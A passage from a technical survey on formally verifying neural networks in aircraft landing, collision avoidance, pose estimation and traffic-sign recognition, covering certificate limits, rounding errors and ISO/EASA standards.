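In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modelled a camera as a neural network. Their system lands an aircraft using a second network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Their model represents the runway as two lines 40 metres apart, and a pixel lights up if a line crosses one of its edges. ReLU units can test for this exactly, so the camera network's weights come from geometry instead of training. A 16 by 16 pixel image needs 17,408 units for each line.

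Perspective involves division, which ReLU units cannot perform exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines would appear in the image. The camera network takes these coordinates as its input, so it needs no division.

Joining the two networks gives a single network that maps positions to commands. The equations of motion determine how much the command can vary across a small region of positions before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. An ordinary robustness verifier then checks that the command stays within that limit. The resulting robustness certificate is one step in a proof of safety, which also needs the equations of motion to set the limit.

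The truth in this case is about which commands are safe. The network never estimates a position, so the proof does not show that it could. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network met its safety requirement, which was to avoid one particular combination of distance, altitude and pitch. Checking one region took 76 seconds on average. Their analysis of the flight path covered only 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or 2 seconds. They acknowledge that their method cannot handle noise in the images and becomes slow as the number of pixels grows.

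### Estimating position from a known sign

A newer version of this approach does estimate position. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026), a camera looks at a flat object of known shape, either a road sign that warns of slow vehicles or a set of runway markings. The network estimates the camera's pose, which is its three position coordinates and three angles. The truth again comes from geometry, because a program draws the black-and-white image an ideal camera would take from each pose.

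They test the network on a grid of poses and then extend the result to the poses in between. Their bound on the error is

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid step, L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the image. Different poses can produce the same image, and δ is the greatest distance between two such poses. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to 0 and L₁ to 1 in their calculations. The bound on the position then has three terms.

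| Term | Road sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error on the grid (ε) | 375.4 mm | 1,963.3 mm |
| Change in the true position (η) | 50.0 mm | 50.0 mm |
| Change in the network's estimate (ηL₁L₂) | 8.3 mm | 19.9 mm |
| **Limit on the error** | **433.7 mm** | **2,033.2 mm** |

These are the three terms of the inequality for numerical outputs in the previous section. A robustness certificate provides only the last term, which is also the smallest. Nearly all of the limit comes from the network's errors at grid poses, which can be measured only because the true poses are known.

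The limit for the runway markings is too high to be very useful. The markings were a scale model 30 centimetres long, and the camera was between 1.2 and 4 metres away and at most 0.6 metres off-centre in each direction. If the error is an ordinary Euclidean distance, a program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of this space would be wrong by at most about 1,640 mm, which is a better guarantee than the network's. In typical cases the network is far more accurate than such a guess, with a median error of 128 mm. For the sign, the network's guarantee is better than that of a fixed guess, which could be wrong by about 820 mm.

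The proof also has two gaps. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to 0 because no two of the millions of poses on their grids produced the same image. But they explain that δ cannot be exactly zero, because a small enough camera movement changes no pixels. The true value may well be small, but checking sampled poses does not prove that it is.

The other gap is the theorem's assumption, expressed by L₁, that a tiny change in pose causes only a tiny change in the image. In a black-and-white image, a pixel flips all at once when an edge crosses it, so no finite L₁ is exactly right. The published error limits are therefore less certain than the word "certified" suggests, although every error measured on synthetic images was below them.

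The same paper offers a way to check whether a given image could have come from the model, a question Yang and Rinard left open. The detector first estimates the pose. It then draws the ideal image for many poses within the error limit around that estimate and compares each one with the input. An exact match proves that the model can produce the image. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the claim that the search covers every possible image again relies on L₁.

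Real images rarely match exactly, so the method also allows a limited number of wrong pixels. By the method's formula, 100 wrong pixels would add only about 1.7 mm to the position limit for the sign. Other objects in view could change far more pixels, so Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the space of poses into cells and, for each cell, erase every pixel that the target could not occupy. If other objects remain visible, the method may return several candidate poses, and it guarantees only that one of them is close to the true pose.

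They tried this on 1,320 frames from a real camera, with the pose restricted to a small range of heights, distances and angles. In the frames they show, the errors are within the limits. This tests the camera model as well as the network, since a proof about ideal images does not apply to a real camera that behaves differently.

Older geometric methods were often more accurate. On simulated images of the sign, one had a median position error of 3.7 mm, compared with 57.3 mm for the network. But it produced a usable answer for only 84% of the images, and its orientation error on those reached 66 degrees. The network produced an answer for every image, and its orientation error never exceeded 11.5 degrees.

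### Assuming an error limit

Most camera systems have no exact model of how a scene becomes an image. Researchers can instead assume a limit on the network's errors, called a perception contract, and prove that the vehicle is safe if the limit holds. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) is one of the landing studies.

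The proof covers the vehicle and its controller, but not the network. Researchers use recorded examples to check whether the network's estimates stay within the contract, because the network and its surroundings are too complex to analyse. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also describes contracts as assumed bounds on accuracy, sufficient for a proof about the whole system. It proposes a probabilistic guarantee that also covers how well the model fits the place where the system will operate.

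A method like Tiler could supply the missing bound on the network's error. Suppose a controller provably keeps a car in its lane as long as the estimated offset is wrong by at most 15 centimetres. The road-camera network provably meets that limit on at least 99% of its state space. This would not prove that the car is safe, because the car might enter a state in the remaining 1%, where the limit is unproven.

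### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Real surroundings are harder to model than a road made of three painted lines. One alternative is to reconstruct a scene from photographs as a "Gaussian splat", a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a program can draw from any viewpoint. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes provable bounds on every image the program could draw as the camera and parts of the scene vary continuously, then passes these bounds through a network to bound its outputs.

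This is a way to carry out Tiler's step 3 for much more realistic scenes. The truth comes from the camera position and the scene's contents, which the user chooses. In their conference slides, Ji and colleagues say they aim to find the regions where a network's predictions are reliably correct and those where they are not.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Abstract Rendering* (2025), computed such bounds for scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. Its method ran 2 to 14 times faster than the one existing method, which worked on scenes built from meshes. The bounds hold for images rendered from the reconstruction. If the reconstruction lacks an object in the real street, a proof about the reconstruction does not cover what a real camera would record there.

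### Aircraft advice from a reference table

For some tasks, a table already lists the correct outputs. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, from the previous section, takes its advice from large tables. Engineers computed them in advance by calculating the expected penalty for each possible manoeuvre in each situation. The tables need gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained small networks to imitate them. Such a network is correct if it gives the same advice as the table.

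Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, check this completely by rounding every input to the nearest grid point of the table before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only 860,672 inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them in less than a second.

Rounding also makes the prediction constant within each grid cell, so robustness within a cell needs no separate proof. If the right advice is defined as the table's entry at the nearest grid point, the true label is constant within the cell too. Comparing the prediction with the label once per cell then shows whether the network is correct throughout that cell.

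Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data, so they generated their own table with open-source software. Their smaller network matched the table at 96.9% of the grid points and their larger one at 98.5%. The smaller network therefore gave different advice from the table in about 27,000 cells, and the larger one in about 12,600. Within these cells, the networks' predictions are perfectly stable but wrong by the standard of the table.

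Average agreement can hide where the errors are. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five widely used public networks with the ACAS Xu tables point by point in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*.

| The table's advice | Agreement of the five networks |
|---|---|
| No manoeuvre needed | 92.3% to 98.5% |
| Turn left or right | 57.4% to 70.0% |

The networks did worst where the advice matters most. The table used to train the public networks is not available and could differ from the one in this comparison, which may explain part of the disagreement. The comparison also covers only individual grid points, so it does not prove anything about the regions between them.

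Boniol and colleagues propose to replace the network by compressing each table into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart with shared branches, which gives exactly the same advice as the table. One diagram represents a table of nearly 90 million situations with about 484,000 nodes. The circularity objection holds in practice here, because the diagram makes the network unnecessary.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* keeps the network but checks it over whole regions. The team fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the space of the remaining three inputs into 304,000 boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, a verifier must prove that the network gives only advisories that the table gives at its corners. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory.

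Bound propagation settled most boxes in about a quarter of an hour, and exact solvers needed two to three days for the rest. Judging from the memory allocated to failed boxes in the paper, about 170 failed for each of the team's own networks, compared with about 40,000 for an older public network. In those boxes, the system uses a stored piece of the table instead of the network. The combined system therefore gives only permitted advice in every box, at least for the two fixed speeds.

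Advice that differs from the table may also be safe, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) checks the networks against the motion of the aircraft instead. A verifier finds every advisory that the networks might give in each small cell of situations, and the equations of motion give the cells that the aircraft could reach next. If repeating this calculation never reaches a near-collision, the aircraft stay safe whichever of those advisories they receive, provided the equations describe their motion correctly.

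A standard of this kind can also be too strict. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) required networks to give an advisory only in situations that later advisories could still make safe. The verifier found thousands of counterexamples. The requirement was partly responsible, because it forced networks to switch from one advisory to another at an exact point, which no network can do in every situation. The paper suggests allowing the switch anywhere within a small region, where either advisory would count as correct.

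## What a certificate can support in a safety argument

For most vision tasks, nobody has a table of right answers or an exact camera model, but a developer can still use a robustness certificate in a safety argument. A safety argument is a set of claims, each with its own evidence, that together support a conclusion. For a network that tells speed-limit signs apart, the conclusion might be that the prediction is right for every image in a stated region. Supporting that conclusion takes four claims, and the certificate supports only one of them.

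### The argument for one 30 sign

Suppose a developer has a clear photograph x of a 30 sign. The region B contains every image that differs from x by at most 2/255 per pixel. A verifier has proved that the network predicts "30" for every image in B.

Let f be the network as the verifier models it, and let d be the program that runs in the car. For any image x′ in B, the argument is

d(x′) = f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) = c(x′).

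Each equals sign is a separate claim.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| d(x′) = f(x′) | The program in the car gives the same class as the verified model | A proven limit on how far the program's scores can differ from the model's |
| f(x′) = f(x) | The prediction does not change in B | The robustness certificate |
| f(x) = c(x) | The prediction is right for the photograph | A trustworthy label for the photograph |
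| c(x) = c(x′) | Every image in B shows a 30 sign | A reason that covers the whole region |

The last three rows restate the equivalence proved earlier, and the first row extends it from the model to the program.

To support the claim about the photograph, the developer needs to know where its label came from. Several people could read the sign independently from the full camera image. If they saw only the small, blurred crop that the network receives, they could all make the same mistake. An up-to-date record of which sign stands at that spot would be better evidence.

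A sample of altered images is not enough to support the claim about the rest of B, because B contains far too many images to inspect individually. A simple calculation helps when the region is this small. If the digits are at least 100 brightness levels (out of 255) darker than their background and every pixel changes by at most 2 levels, the digits are still at least 96 levels darker. The developer must then assume only that a digit that keeps nearly all its contrast is still the same digit, which few people would dispute.

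The same calculation fails for the larger changes in the earlier experiments on handwritten digits. A change of 0.4 per pixel is 102 levels, enough to erase these digits, so the developer would need another source of region labels.

Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for a failure in another. Suppose someone labelled the photograph "80" by mistake, and the network predicts "80" too. Even if the certificate is valid, the program matches the model perfectly, and every image in B shows a 30 sign, the car will read "80" throughout the region, and a better verifier would not reveal the mistake.

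### Rounding errors in the certificate

Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the results of calculations. A computed certificate can therefore slightly overstate the network's robustness.

The linear score from the first section had a certified radius of 8/5 = 1.6. The usual 64-bit format stores 1.6 as the nearest number it can represent, which is about 1.60000000000000009. A ball of that radius extends about 0.00000000000000009 past the decision boundary, so the computed certificate is false.

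Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, found that even small rounding errors can invalidate certificates in practice. They searched for inputs within the computed radius that received a different prediction. A sound certificate rules these out, so the search should never have succeeded. Its success rate was over 50% for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network.

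These figures use ordinary rounded arithmetic for the distance between the two inputs. When Jin and colleagues also allowed for rounding in the distance, the rates were lower but still above zero. The rates show that the published guarantees were false as stated, but because they come from a deliberate search, they do not show how often rounding would change a prediction on the road.

Jin and colleagues show that no fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is sound in general, because the error in the radius depends on the data and the model, including the number of input features and calculations. In some cases, even a margin of 0.1 was not enough.

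A proposed alternative is rounded interval arithmetic, in which each calculation gives a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. The certificate uses the lower limit for the radius, which in the linear example is just under 1.6 and therefore valid.

### When the program differs from the model

Even a correct certificate for f may not hold for d. Rounded arithmetic can give different results when a program adds the same numbers in a different order, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate with a short sum. In the 64-bit format,

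(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The exact answer is 1. The first order loses the 1 because the format lacks the precision to keep it when it is added to such a large number. The result also depends on the number format. With 2²⁴ in place of 2⁵³, the first order gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and parallel hardware may add them in an order that varies from run to run. The same photograph can therefore get slightly different scores on two computers, or in two runs on the same computer.

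Interval arithmetic does not solve this problem. A verifier that used the second order would calculate both limits as exactly 1, because nothing needs rounding, but a car that used the first order would get 0. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic helps only if the car uses it too.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal model without being sound for the deployed program. They also tested several well-known verifiers, all of which failed to guarantee the behaviour of the deployed networks. The team had built these networks to mislead the verifiers, so the result does not show that ordinary networks often fail this way. The result matters most to a developer who gets a network from someone else and relies on a certificate to show it is safe.

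The developer needs to prove only that d and f choose the same class, not that they produce identical scores. Suppose the verifier proves that the score for "30" is at least 0.4 higher than every other score throughout B. If each score in the car differs from the model's score by at most 0.1, the lead is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the class is the same. If the scores can differ by 0.25, the lead could disappear, so the claim is unproved.

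The limit on the difference must hold for every number format and order of calculation that the car might use. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because developers can limit its rounding errors. Running d and f on the same test images can reveal a difference but cannot prove that there is none elsewhere in B.

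### Design time and run time

All of this evidence is available only while the developer is designing the system. The photograph has a label that people can check, and a verifier can run overnight. On the road, the camera records a new image z, and the car has no label that gives c(z).

Without that label, the car has no evidence for the claim about the centre, even if it can certify its prediction for z.

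The one exception is when z lies inside B, because the design-time argument already covers that case. The car could check this by comparing z with the stored photograph pixel by pixel, but a photograph taken from a moving car will almost never match a stored one to within two brightness levels at every pixel.

A certificate at run time can show that an attack smaller than its radius has not changed the prediction. Its only use for judging correctness is that its absence can serve as a warning. If the car cannot certify "80", it might wait for a closer view, consult a map or keep to a lower speed. This is a reasonable precaution, because certificates were more common among correct predictions than incorrect ones in the traffic-sign experiments. But some certified predictions were wrong, so the car should still make its other checks when it obtains a certificate.

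Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates might be useful for ranking inputs by risk, though only as a rule of thumb. They also recommend that only people with trusted access to the model should see a certificate, because an attacker can use it to learn where a different prediction can and cannot be found.

Time is another obstacle. A verifier can take minutes to certify one image, while a car may pass a sign within a few seconds.

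The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on machine learning in its *Concept Paper*, whose second issue dates from March 2024. One objective is to monitor whether inputs stay within acceptable conditions and whether confidence in the output is at the expected level. Users should be trained in procedures for handling the results, and the system should warn them of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act. A missing certificate could contribute to this monitoring, but someone would have to decide in advance how the system or its user should respond.

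### What the standards ask for

The main international standard on proofs of robustness is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* that covers formal methods. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". Neither this definition nor a robustness certificate refers to the correct output.

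In the ISO/IEC standard, a stability criterion is a test of whether stability holds over a stated set of inputs. Using one requires information about the right answer, because the criterion "relies on pre-existing information of the expected output". The developer may already have this information or may get it from another source, such as a simulation. The criterion suits sets of inputs where "the expected answer is known to be similar", which is close to label constancy.

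The standard's main example also assumes that the network's prediction for the original image is correct. It starts with an image "correctly classified as a car", and the question is whether the network still classifies the image as a car when it is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A developer who follows this wording therefore needs evidence about the true labels as well as a proof of stability.

In a 2022 draft, ISO/IEC wrote that checking stability allows a developer to check whether performance "will hold too". In the published text, ISO/IEC changed "will" to "can", which is more accurate because stability does not guarantee good performance.

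Another change made the text worse. The draft explained that a stable network does not respond to noise and a sensitive one responds to informative changes. This distinction is useful for speed-limit signs, since noise leaves a 30 as a 30, while an informative change could turn it into an 80. But according to a note in the published standard, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the input changes are informative. This contradicts the standard's own definition of sensitivity and is probably an editing mistake.

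For cars, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a "convincing safety assurance claim". No single one of these properties is enough to establish safety.

ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. It therefore focuses on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument" and leaves developers to work out the claims and evidence for their own system. The document covers verifying datasets separately from verifying the AI system, so checking labels and checking the network are different tasks. An August 2024 draft also included a section on demonstrating safety in the "target execution environment", where the difference between d and f would matter.

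EASA likewise treats robustness as one kind of evidence among several. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably" within its declared operating conditions, and it lists robustness testing alongside verification, performance monitoring and controls on how people label the data.

The slides for EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) make a similar division, listing guarantees that a model will work well on new data as one research task and the robustness of algorithms and models as another. A speed-limit network could be robust but still work poorly on new data, by giving stable but wrong answers for signs it had never seen.
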